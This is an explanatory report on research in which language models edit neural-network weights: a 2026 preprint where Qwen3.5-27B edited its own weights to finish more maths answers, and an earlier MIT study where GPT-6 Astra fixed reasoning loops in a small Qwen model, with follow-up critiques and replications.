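# The November 2026 report that an open AI model rewrote its own weights

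## What was reported, and what it means to change a model's weights

On 16 November 2026 eleven researchers at US universities posted *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, which is a paper made public before any journal or conference has reviewed it. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, and it wrote code that changed some of them. Its best edit raised its share of correct attempts at unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, with no training in between. Six of the researchers work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, one of them jointly with Yale; the others are at Carnegie Mellon, Rutgers, Princeton and Stanford.

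Their main claim is that, "to our knowledge for the first time", a language model has rewritten its own weights by its own reasoning and become better, without training. They call this self-rewriting. Two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, to edit the weights of a small Qwen model, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. In the Illinois experiments, the editor and the edited model are the same.

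"Rewrote its own weights" here means that the model edited a second set of weights. The model that reasons and writes the code keeps its published weights for the whole session. The researchers' software loads the edited set only when the model requests a test run. This means the model does not change while it is reasoning, and a bad edit cannot garble the reasoning that produced it.

The authors revised the preprint within days. The abstract that Fan and colleagues have on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, is that of the first version; the text dated 19 November has a new one. The results agree, and both abstracts give the gain as 6.6 points. The framing became more ambitious. In the first abstract the authors asked whether a model can rewrite its own weights to make itself better, and answered that it can. In the second they added the claim to be first and called self-rewriting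 "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", meaning a process in which an improved system becomes better at improving itself. (They also end the later text by asking that a person approve every such model before use.)

The first abstract describes each edit as "replacing the last", which the second changes to "improving on the last". The first wording is more exact, because every session started again from the published weights and no edit built on an earlier one. The second is easy to misread on this point, although the edits that the model submitted did each score higher than the one before.

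### Inside the model

The "27B" in Qwen3.5-27B means that the model has about 27 billion weights. These are numbers arranged in grids, called matrices, and lists, called vectors.

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, 64 in this model. The list that one layer passes to the next is called the token's hidden state. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Both end in an output matrix, which produces the result they add to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts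 again.

According to Fan and colleagues, one row of an MLP output matrix in the 27B model holds 17,408 weights, which together compute one of the several thousand numbers in the hidden state. Trying to improve the model's algebra by changing one weight by hand is therefore hopeless. An editor needs a way to find a pattern across many weights at once.

Qwen3.5 is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released it in February 2026. The models accept images as well as text, and they can write out a long passage of reasoning before giving a final answer. Fan and colleagues used the 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B models. By November, Qwen had newer models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, was already running a newer 27B model at the start of the month.

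Qwen3.5 mixes two kinds of attention, and the difference matters for the edits. A full-attention layer keeps a growing record of every earlier token and uses all of it to process each new one. A linear-attention layer has a memory of fixed size. Each token updates that memory, and older content fades. In the 27B model, 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention. How fast their memory fades depends partly on numbers stored among the weights, including one called the time-step bias, which an editor can change like any others.

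### Training, prompting and editing

Developers normally change weights by training. They run the model on an example and measure the error as a single number, the loss L. For each weight w they then compute the gradient ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A program called an optimizer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

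w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, and nobody decides what any particular weight should be. Training works very well, but it takes much more memory than running the model, and large models also require a cluster of machines and people who can operate a training pipeline.

Other common ways of getting better answers leave the weights unchanged. A user can write a better prompt, or run the model inside software that checks its work and has it try again, but the improvement lasts only while that prompt or software is in use. Letting the model reason for longer also helps, but each answer then takes more computation.

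The edits that Fan and colleagues studied last, as training does, and add no computation per answer. The new values come from reasoning and ordinary code, and the researchers' software refused any code that computed gradients or ran an optimizer. This distinguishes their work from SEAL, an earlier method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) described in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In SEAL, a reinforcement-learning loop first trains a model to write useful "self-edits", which are instructions and data for an update. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, then uses them to change the weights.

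The 27B model used data, even though the process is described as "no training". It had 3,000 practice problems with reference answers, could see which of its own answers were right, and kept or dropped an edit according to test scores on such problems. Like training, this is a search guided by graded examples. But the model had no formula for turning errors into new weight values, so it had to propose the values itself.

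### Removing a direction

One type of edit recurs in the experiments. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to something about the text. To find one, the editor can average the hidden states from answers that finish, average those from answers that run on too long, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, that difference is a direction u. Direction removal weakens what a matrix W writes along u:

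W becomes W − a u uᵀ W

The number a is the fraction to remove. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and for some input a matrix writes (4, 3) into it. Let u = (1, 0) and a = 0.05. The part of (4, 3) along u is 4, and five per cent of that is 0.2, so after the edit the matrix writes (3.8, 3).

The edit makes this change once, in the stored numbers, so running the model requires no extra step. Take W to have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1.5, 1) then gives 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 and 0 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 3, which is the (4, 3) above. The edit multiplies the first row by 0.95, making it (1.9, 0.95), and leaves the second row alone. The same input now gives (3.8, 3). For every other input, the output's component along u also shrinks by 5%.

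Real directions span many coordinates. If u = (0.6, 0.8), the part of (4, 3) along u is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Five per cent of that is 0.24, so the edit subtracts 0.24 × (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix outputs (3.856, 2.808). This changes both numbers but leaves anything at right angles to u unchanged. Setting a = 1 removes the direction completely, and a larger value reverses it. For example, with a = 5 and u = (1, 0), the matrix would output (−16, 3).

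Researchers had removed directions from weights before the 27B model did, choosing the behaviour, the layers and the strength themselves. Fan and colleagues gave the model helper functions for both steps, one that computes the difference between two averages and another that applies the formula. The model chose which answers to contrast, which layers to edit and how much to remove. It could also make edits without the helpers, and the edit behind the 63.8% result was a simple increase in the time-step biases.

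### Answers that never finish

The maths results depend heavily on a grading rule. Every answer has a token limit that includes the reasoning, which was 16,384 tokens in the main evaluation. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the answer counts as wrong, even if the correct result already appears in the reasoning.

Fan and colleagues had each model, with its published weights, answer the same 256 practice problems once at that budget. The last column of this table shows what remains after the two columns before it.

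| Model | Layers | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 12.9% | 86.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 49.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 52.0% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 61.7% | 35.2% | 3.1% |

Models of every size were almost always right when they finished an answer, and they lost nearly all their marks by running out of tokens. Finished answers were wrong somewhat more often on the 490 held-out problems, which were not available in any editing session. On those, the 27B model got 57.2% of its attempts right, ran out of tokens on 33.6%, and finished with a wrong answer on about 9%.

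The score depends heavily on the token budget. When the researchers cut the budget to 4,096 tokens, the 27B model's accuracy on practice problems was 18.8%, and 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens before finishing. An edit could therefore raise the score by making the model finish sooner, without improving its mathematical ability. The researchers ruled out the crudest edits of this kind, which make the model stop early regardless of the problem. But a higher score on this test is still mainly evidence that more answers finished within the budget, and it doesn't show by itself that the model got better at mathematics.

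Some answers reach the length limit because the problem is long and the model is still making progress. Others reach it because the model is stuck in a loop. In one loop, the 27B model wrote "The final answer is 6. I will write it out" and two similar sentences, then repeated all four until the limit. On another problem, the model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered. Some of these problems are easy, and the correct result appears within the first few per cent of the reasoning.

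Fan and colleagues used a file-compression program to count loops automatically. Repetitive text compresses well, so they classed an answer as looping if it ran out of tokens and its last 6,000 characters shrank to under 15% of their size. By that measure, 5.6% of the 27B model's answers to the held-out problems looped, or about one in six of the answers that ran out of tokens. None of the unfinished practice answers looped at the smaller budget of 4,096 tokens; they were too long to fit within it.

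Why a loop starts is less certain than why it continues. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. In the writing that models learn from, a phrase that has just occurred several times is quite likely to occur again. Each repetition therefore makes the next more probable, until the model almost never picks anything else. Sampling settings that favour likely tokens make the loop even harder to break. Fan and colleagues used such settings, drawing each token from at most the 20 most likely at a temperature of 0.6. Reasoning models can also loop because their reasoning ends only when they produce a closing marker, and after a sentence announcing the final answer, the most likely continuation may be another announcement instead of that marker.

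The hidden states of one looping answer fit this account. Over the last hundred tokens that Fan and colleagues examined, the 27B model returned to almost exactly the same state every 32 tokens, in every layer they had data for. An answer that finished showed no such repetition. With only one answer of each kind, this is more an illustration than a test. The data also come from a loop already under way, so they can't show how it began.

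According to the MIT researchers' abstract, which Willison quotes, Qwen's documentation warns of reasoning loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model the researchers edited. GPT-6 Astra tried to remove those loops.

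## The MIT experiment two weeks earlier: a stronger model edits a small one

On 2 November 2026, four MIT researchers published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). It describes eight experiments in which GPT-6 Astra read, repaired or wrote the weights of other neural networks without training them. The researchers call this weight-space programming, and they predict that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them, replacing the simple optimisers that developers use now.

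In the last of the eight experiments, which drew the most attention, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest relative of the Illinois model in this report. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

### How Astra stopped the loops

Astra's task was to make the small model better at maths. It had the model's weights loaded in a Python session, practice problems from two maths datasets, and a budget of 50 forward passes. Each forward pass was one request to run the model on a batch, which could hold hundreds of problems or texts. Astra could not write a training loop. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt also mentioned looping as a possible problem, without saying how to fix it.

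Astra first looked at the model's own answers and confirmed that loops were the main problem, then needed a direction that represented looping. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs this step from the logs the MIT researchers released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning stuck in repetition. It ran all eight texts through the model, recorded the hidden state of every token at one layer, and used the difference between the looping and productive averages as its direction u.

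The edits went into the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19, out of 24. Each column of such a matrix belongs to one internal unit of the MLP and holds what that unit writes into the hidden state when it is active. Astra applied the direction-removal formula to these columns at different strengths a, and tested each version on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems correct |
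|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, a = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, a = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, a = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, a = 6 | 55% |

The last row is the edit that Astra kept. It covers the 64 columns in each of the two layers that wrote the most along u during looping text. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

At a = 6, the edit reverses whatever these columns write along u and makes it five times as large. Many accounts instead say that Astra removed or subtracted the loop direction. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, checked the published weights and found that they fit the formula with a = 6 almost exactly. Syed also found that the chosen units write 40–56% more along u in looping answers than in finished ones, so the reversed push is strongest when the model is looping.

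According to Barry's reading of the logs, finding u took about 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours. Astra settled on the edit after about ten hours and used its last 17 forward passes to re-test it. Franzen reports that the whole session lasted 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service that was down.

The MIT researchers then ran the original and the edited model on benchmarks that Astra had not seen:

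| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

An edit developed on maths problems also improved the IFEval score because the model loops on many kinds of tasks, and the edit helps whenever it loops.

By contrast, Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, rarely loops. Astra also tried to improve its maths, but the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The MIT researchers concluded that the Qwen edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

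Two checks support the Qwen numbers. An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs, re-ran the test and got 51.0%. Syed ran the published weights and got 55.7%. Both scores include correct final results from unfinished answers, which the Illinois grading rule does not allow. Under that rule, Syed's score is 52.1%.

It is much less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the MIT researchers ran one session per budget and that a larger budget did not always help. The session with 25 forward passes produced an edit that scored 14.1% on MATH-500. On IFEval it scored 39.9%, below the 49.0% that Astra reached with 10 passes. With one session at each budget, nobody can tell how much of the 48.1% was due to luck in the search.

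### The score without thinking

Qwen3.5-0.8B's long reasoning ("thinking") mode is off by default, but all the scores above are with it on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model got 44–52% on MATH-500 with thinking off and the same token budget. Syed measured 41.0%.

This comparison weakens the headline more than any other. A user who wanted better maths from this model could have had nearly all of the gain by leaving a setting unchanged. The edit raised a mode that barely worked to about the level of the mode that already worked.

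The edited model also needs many tokens to reach that level. Half of its answers in Syed's run used 23,000 tokens or more. The score would have been 6.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 27.5% with a limit of 16,000. In favour of the edit, the answers that finished were right 76.8% of the time, though the problems a model finishes are probably the easier ones.

### Reading weights and running code

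The MIT post opens by claiming that Astra can tell what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights". A reader could easily take the Qwen result as the most impressive example of this. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what Astra could use in each of the eight experiments. The table below follows that list.

| Task | Weights | How Astra worked | Result |
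|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Read the numbers, no tools | 4 of 4 |
| 2. Name the shape an image network draws | 24,000 | Read the numbers, no tools | 3 of 3 |
| 3. Name a text model's language and find its copying parts | 7.2 million | Python | Correct for all 3 models |
| 4. Repair a car controller | 172,000 | Read and wrote numbers, no tools | 0% to 100% success |
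| 5. Write networks that play simple games | 20,000 | Wrote numbers, no tools | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| 6. Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 forward passes | Beat trained opponents |
| 7. Spot which model flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed from weights alone, 3 of 3 with attention patterns |
| 8. Improve Qwen's maths | 0.8 billion | Python, 50 forward passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |

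Astra worked from raw numbers alone in just three experiments (1, 2 and 4), all on networks thousands of times smaller than Qwen3.5-0.8B. (In experiment 5 the weights started at zero, so there was nothing to read.) It wrote programs in every experiment on a language model. Honnibal argues that doing both jobs with one technique would imply a deep grasp of what weights mean, but that using two unrelated techniques doesn't. Willison also treats the two as separate topics. The objection seems right, because Astra found the Qwen fix by running the model, measuring it and writing code, as people do, rather than by looking at 800 million numbers.

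Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, takes this further. To stop a model from looping, Goedecke would have written some looping and some normal texts, taken the difference in the model's internal states, and trimmed the weights that contributed most to it, as Astra did. This counts against the MIT researchers' claim that such skills go "well past what we'd expect from humans", but not against the result. The result is still worth knowing about because it shows a model doing a competent researcher's afternoon of work, or in this case ten hours of it.

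Maier assessed how well the MIT researchers measured each result. Experiments 4, 5, 6 and 8 come out well because they rest on many trials. The car controller, for example, failed in all 256 episodes before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 after it. Maier still has reservations about the games. Astra worked out a simple program for them, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and translated it into weights, but the MIT researchers did not run the obvious baseline, which is the same program as ordinary code.

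The reading experiments are weaker evidence. Astra named four games and three shapes correctly, which is only seven answers, and the game networks' inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke shows that three lines of Python turn those weights into a heat map on which a person could recognise most of the games. Astra also picked the flattering model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. One result in experiment 3 is stronger. In all three models, Astra listed exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text, using a method that human researchers had already published.

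*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) supports this ranking. It repeated the MIT study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor, mostly on newly trained networks, with grading rules set before each experiment began. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. It answered "English" all 15 times when asked which language a small text model had learned from, although only one of the three models had learned from English. On the flattering models, Claude did better than Astra, choosing correctly 6 times out of 6 from the weights alone. However, Kundu had also given Claude the models' vocabulary and the table that turns tokens into hidden states.

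### Why the edit is a form of activation steering

Researchers have long been able to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. One way to do this is activation steering, which adds some amount of a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Wang and colleagues at UC San Diego argue that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering.

Let h be the list of activities of an MLP's internal units at some token. The original output matrix W writes Wh into the hidden state. After an edit to all columns, the matrix writes

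W′h = Wh − a (uᵀWh) u

The bracket is a single number, the amount that the original matrix would have written along u. So the edited matrix gives the same result as the original matrix followed by a push along u of −a times that number. If the edit covers only 64 columns, the number includes only what those 64 units write.

For example, the small matrix from the previous section has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so for the input (1.5, 1) it writes (4, 3). With u = (1, 0) and a = 6, the weight edit multiplies the first row by −5, which gives (−10, −5), and the matrix now writes (−20, 3). Steering leaves the matrix unchanged, measures the 4 along u in its output, and adds −24 in that direction, which also gives (−20, 3). The two methods agree for every other input as well.

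The simplest kind of steering adds the same amount at every token. Astra's version is context-dependent, because the push grows with the activity of the edited units. Wang and colleagues kept the direction u but trained a new "sensing vector" to set the strength of the push, which improved the results further.

Constant steering can also go into the weights, though less directly, because Qwen3.5's matrices have no bias terms, the numbers that add a fixed amount to an output. When Syed trained a small edit against the loops, it mostly changed what a few internal channels in the first three layers write. These channels' activity hardly changes from token to token, so the edit adds nearly the same vector every time. To test this, Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which then scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the model with the weight edit and 11.5% for the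 model with neither.

For weight changes in general, the match is only approximate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had shown earlier in the year that it holds to first order, that is, for small changes. The match is exact for Astra's edit because the edited matrix is the last step before the MLP's output joins the hidden state.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra acted "like a clever researcher" who combined known steering techniques with synthetic data, and that "native weight editing" is the wrong name. The equivalence shows that the edit needed no new kind of insight into weights, but it also means that the steering can be described as a weight edit. Steering needs extra software every time the model runs, while Astra's change is in the file, so anyone who downloads the file gets it. "Weight edit" is therefore an accurate description of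 what Astra produced, and the dispute is over how Astra found it.

### Other routes to the same score

Seen as steering, most of Astra's long search becomes a textbook problem. The direction u is fixed, and what remains is one number per column, which Barry collects in a list v. At a token with activities h, the edit pushes the hidden state by v · h along u. A good v should push hard during loops and hardly at all during useful reasoning. Barry marked tokens of both kinds in the model's own answers and asked for

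- v · h ≤ −δ at looping tokens, so that the push away from u is at least δ
- |v · h| ≤ ε at productive tokens, so that the push there stays small
- the smallest possible sum of the absolute values |v_j|

This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Minimising that sum tends to set most of the numbers to exactly zero, so solving the problem selects the columns as well as the strengths. No v meets every condition, so Barry allowed violations at a penalty. Each solve took about a minute. Barry kept the eight most important columns in each layer and solved again for only those.

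| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from real loops | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

(Astra's count is slightly below 131,072 because some of the new values round back to the old ones.)

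In the last row, no language model was involved in finding the direction or the strengths, though the edit still uses layers 15 and 19, which Barry took from Astra. The linear program replaces eight hours of trial and error, but Barry already knew that the trouble was a loop and where an edit would work. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than real answers from the model. In Barry's tests, the advantage was about four points on each of the maths benchmarks and absent on IFEval. Perhaps a good choice of columns makes up for a worse direction.

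The MIT post also lacks a comparison with ordinary training. Syed used gradient descent to train only a few weights, with the model's own correct answers as examples. Training 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0% at a limit of 4,096 tokens, and each of Syed's edits took at most nine minutes to train on one GPU. Astra's edit still scored higher at Astra's limit of 32,768 tokens, with 52.1% against 45.7% for the best of Syed's full-strength edits.

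Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's trained edits at half strength scored 62.2% and used about half as many tokens per answer as Astra's edit alone. This is higher than any score with thinking turned off, so it is the best evidence that Astra's edit contributes something that stopping sooner does not. Syed tentatively suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the trained edit ends it in time.

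In Kundu's replication, Claude fixed the same small model in yet another place, with edits that all acted at the output. They raised MATH-500 from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 forward passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. One part rescaled the final hidden state, which has the same effect as sampling at a higher temperature. The model picks unlikely tokens more often, so it can leave a loop more easily. Another part changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or the marker that ends its reasoning. The rescaling alone brought MATH-500 to about 21% and accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Claude's edits didn't help on Gemma 3 270M either.

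So at least three fixes stop the loops, one in the first layers, one in the middle and one at the output, and Syed's and Astra's fixes point in almost unrelated directions. This makes it hard to accept the MIT researchers' claim that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights". The loops were real, but no single place in the weights caused them, and almost anything that reliably stopped the repetition recovered much the same score.

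Other follow-up work suggests the method has uses beyond loops. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) covers six tasks, four editor models and three families of edited models. The editors received sixteen worked examples and tried to write into the weights what a model would otherwise learn from examples in its prompt. The edits matched fine-tuning, although in one comparison an editor fell behind when unfinished runs were counted. Syed also cites a study by Hu and colleagues of 16 editing runs on two sizes of model. In that study, one edit of just 1,023 weights raised the score on MATH-500 by 29.45 points.

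### Which objections apply to a model that edits itself

The critics were writing about the MIT post. Honnibal, Goedecke, Maier and Barry published before the Illinois preprint. Wang and colleagues posted a day after the preprint, but they discuss Astra's edit. Some of the critics' points still apply to Fan and colleagues' work.

Honnibal's paper reports only one kind of experiment, in which the model always works through code and test runs. The Illinois researchers define self-rewriting that way, and they have no tool-free results that could make the edits look more impressive than they are.

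The steering argument applies to only some of the edits. When Qwen3.5-27B removes a direction from an output matrix, the algebra above holds and the edit is steering stored in the weights. Its best edit instead raised the time-step biases, which changes how quickly a linear-attention layer discards earlier information. The effect on the hidden state depends on everything the layer has processed so far, so a push along one fixed direction would not reproduce it. But a general increase in one kind of bias is a simple change that a person could also have tried.

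The objection that the edit removes an obstacle and adds no ability applies fully to the 27B model, which, like the small one, loses most of its marks on answers that never finish. The comparison with thinking switched off is probably less damaging, because the 27B model's thinking mode works and few of its answers loop. Barry's and Syed's challenge remains open for any self-edit: a solver or a few minutes of training might have found something as good, given the same practice problems.

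Astra is far more capable than Qwen3.5-0.8B, so its success in the MIT experiment doesn't show whether a model could edit its own weights. Qwen3.5-27B had no stronger model to help it, and neither did the 0.8B model in *Self-WSP* (2026), which proposed changes to its own weights. But the 27B model did have help from people. Fan and colleagues gave it ready-made functions for finding and applying a direction, whereas Astra wrote its own program to do both. Goedecke's remark that a human researcher would have known what to do partly describes how the 27B model's edits were made.

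## Eight checked sessions and the gain of 6.6 points

Qwen3.5-27B worked on its own weights in sessions, each of them one conversation in which it could inspect, change and test the weights within fixed limits. In the first session it withdrew its edit, and in the second it gained only 1.1 points on the 490 held-out problems. The gain of 6.6 points came from a later series of eight sessions under new rules, which Fan and colleagues call the second protocol. In this series, the researchers' software tested an edit on problems the model could not access during the session before the model decided whether to submit it.

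The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in five. One of the three edits made no clear difference, one gained 4.0 points and one gained 6.6.

### What changed in the second protocol

The task was the same as in the session that gained 1.1 points. The model saw its own graded answers to 256 practice problems, with each answer limited to 4,096 tokens, and looked for an edit that would let more answers finish without lowering accuracy. It could use 20 forward passes and run code 200 times. Every session started from the published weights, and only the random seed for the model's replies differed.

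The researchers made four main changes:

- They reserved 300 practice problems that the session could neither read nor use. Their software tested each finished edit once, on 256 of these.
- They let one forward pass test up to four edits side by side against the unedited model, on the same problems with the same seeds.
- They told the model to try out each component of an edit by itself and to drop any that did not help in its tests.
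- They sealed the Python session, so that its code could reach only its own folder and the researchers' interface. Earlier sessions had no such barrier, and the researchers had checked every code run afterwards instead.

They also gave each session three hours instead of two and a half, and cut the maximum size of a forward pass from 512 answers to 128. If a pass tests four edits and the unedited model, each version gets only about 25 answers, so one lucky answer raises an edit's score by four points. The unedited model gets 18.8% of practice problems right at 4,096 tokens, or about five in 25. A test this small can reveal an edit that breaks the model, but it can barely detect a gain of a few points.

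The check on reserved problems is much larger. The edited and unedited models each answer the 256 problems twice, which gives 512 pairs of answers and a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a result) of 1.2 to 1.5 points. A gain has to be about twice the standard error to stand out. The model sees the result and replies that it will submit or withdraw its edit. The researchers did not evaluate withdrawn edits further, so nobody knows how they would have done on the held-out problems.

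### What the eight sessions produced

In this table, the figure after ± is the standard error, and the brackets give the 95% interval. The unedited model's accuracy on the held-out problems is 57.2%.

| Session | Passes used | Edit | Gain in reserved check | Decision | Held-out accuracy | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 7 linear-attention layers: time-step bias +3.0 | 2.5 ± 1.2 | Submit | 57.8% | 0.5 [−0.9, 1.9] |
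| 2 | 19 | Layer 63: five times the projection on one direction subtracted | 6.6 ± 1.5 | Submit | 61.3% | 4.0 [2.3, 5.7] |
| 3 | 18 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – | – |
| 4 | 13 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – | – |
| 5 | 17 | Log decay rate +0.5 in layer 62 | 0.2 ± 1.2 | Withdraw | – | – |
| 6 | 18 | Log decay rate −0.5 in 9 layers between 40 and 50 | 0.2 ± 1.2 | Withdraw | – | – |
| 7 | 20 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – | – |
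| 8 | 15 | All 48 linear-attention layers: time-step bias +0.5 | 2.5 ± 1.2 | Submit | 63.8% | 6.6 [5.0, 8.1] |

In sessions 3, 4 and 7, the model dropped every edit after poor results in its own tests. In each of the other five sessions, it kept one edit until the check. It submitted the three edits that gained at least twice the standard error on the check and withdrew the two that gained almost nothing. These choices were sensible, though a one-line rule in the software would have made the same five decisions.

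The check was a poor guide to the size of the final gain. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in it. On the held-out problems, session 1's edit gained 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and session 8's gained 6.6. Part of the mismatch is probably chance. Another part may come from the token limit, which was 4,096 in the check and 16,384 in the held-out evaluation, since an edit can rescue different answers at each limit.

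The headline gain of 6.6 points is the best result of eight sessions. If a withdrawal counts as a gain of zero, the average over the eight sessions is (0.5 + 4.0 + 6.6) / 8, or about 1.4 points. Someone who ran a single session under these rules should expect about that much on average, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of an edit that clearly helps.

### How the best edit makes the model forget faster

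Session 8's edit adds 0.5 to every time-step bias in the model. The effect of this change depends on how a linear-attention layer updates its memory.

The layer has several heads, which work in parallel, and each head's memory is a matrix S. For every token, the head computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which is the content to store under that label. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the type of layer that Qwen3.5 uses, called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory changes at token t as follows:

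S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The part in brackets partly erases whatever the memory held under the current key, and the last term writes the new value there. The number β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the head erases and writes. The number α_t, also between 0 and 1, shrinks everything already in the memory, whether or not it relates to the current token. If α_t is 0.9 at every token, old content falls to about 12% of its original strength after 20 tokens.

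Yang and colleagues took the formula for α_t from an earlier design, Mamba2, and left it out of their paper. The Qwen team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, wrote it out for a later model with the same type of layer:

α_t = exp(−exp(A) × softplus(w · x_t + b))

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, w is a list of learned weights, b is the time-step bias and A is the log decay rate, which the model changed in sessions 5 and 6. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive and rises with z, so a larger b makes α_t smaller and the memory fade faster. The study notes *Gated Delta Net 学习*, by zhen8838, give the same formula for Qwen3.5.

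Suppose that for one head exp(A) is 0.069 and w · x_t + b is −4 at every token. Then softplus(−4) is 0.01815, multiplying by exp(A) gives 0.00125, and α is exp(−0.00125) = 0.99875. The edit changes −4 to −3.5, so softplus rises to 0.02975, the product to 0.00205, and α falls to 0.99795. This small difference compounds because α applies at every token. The table shows how much of an old memory survives, ignoring anything the head overwrites. The last column applies session 1's much larger change to the same head.

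| Tokens later | Before any edit | Bias +0.5 (session 8) | Bias +3.0 (session 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 81% | 12% |
| 500 | 53% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 2,000 | 8.2% | 1.6% | practically 0 |

These numbers are invented, but a head like this is realistic. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly memory fades in Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size. In 66.9% of the heads, old content shrinks to e⁻¹⁰ of its strength, about one part in 22,000, in fewer than 8,000 tokens. The head in the example takes about 8,000 tokens to fade this much before the edit and 4,900 after it.

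The edit affects some heads more than others. At most, it makes the memory fade e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as fast, which happens in heads where w · x_t + b is far below zero. Where w · x_t + b is 3, the memory fades only about 16% faster.

The edit affects every linear-attention layer but changes very few numbers. Each of these layers has 48 heads that store values, according to the model card that Qwen publishes with the weights. vLLM's *qwen3 next*, code for running an earlier Qwen model with this type of layer, appears to store one bias per head. If this model does the same, the edit changes 48 layers × 48 heads = 2,304 numbers, or about one weight in 12 million.

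How the edit speeds up forgetting is much clearer than why faster forgetting should help. Fan and colleagues report the model's own explanation, which is that its long reasoning gets stuck less when the layers forget faster. This is plausible, but it would need a test to confirm it. A memory of fixed size fills up, and Yang and colleagues found that without fading, old and new content pile up until the model can't tell them apart. Other details of attention also affect whether a model stops. The Qwen team tested a version of their later model whose full-attention layers had no information about token positions, and it was much more likely to generate text endlessly.

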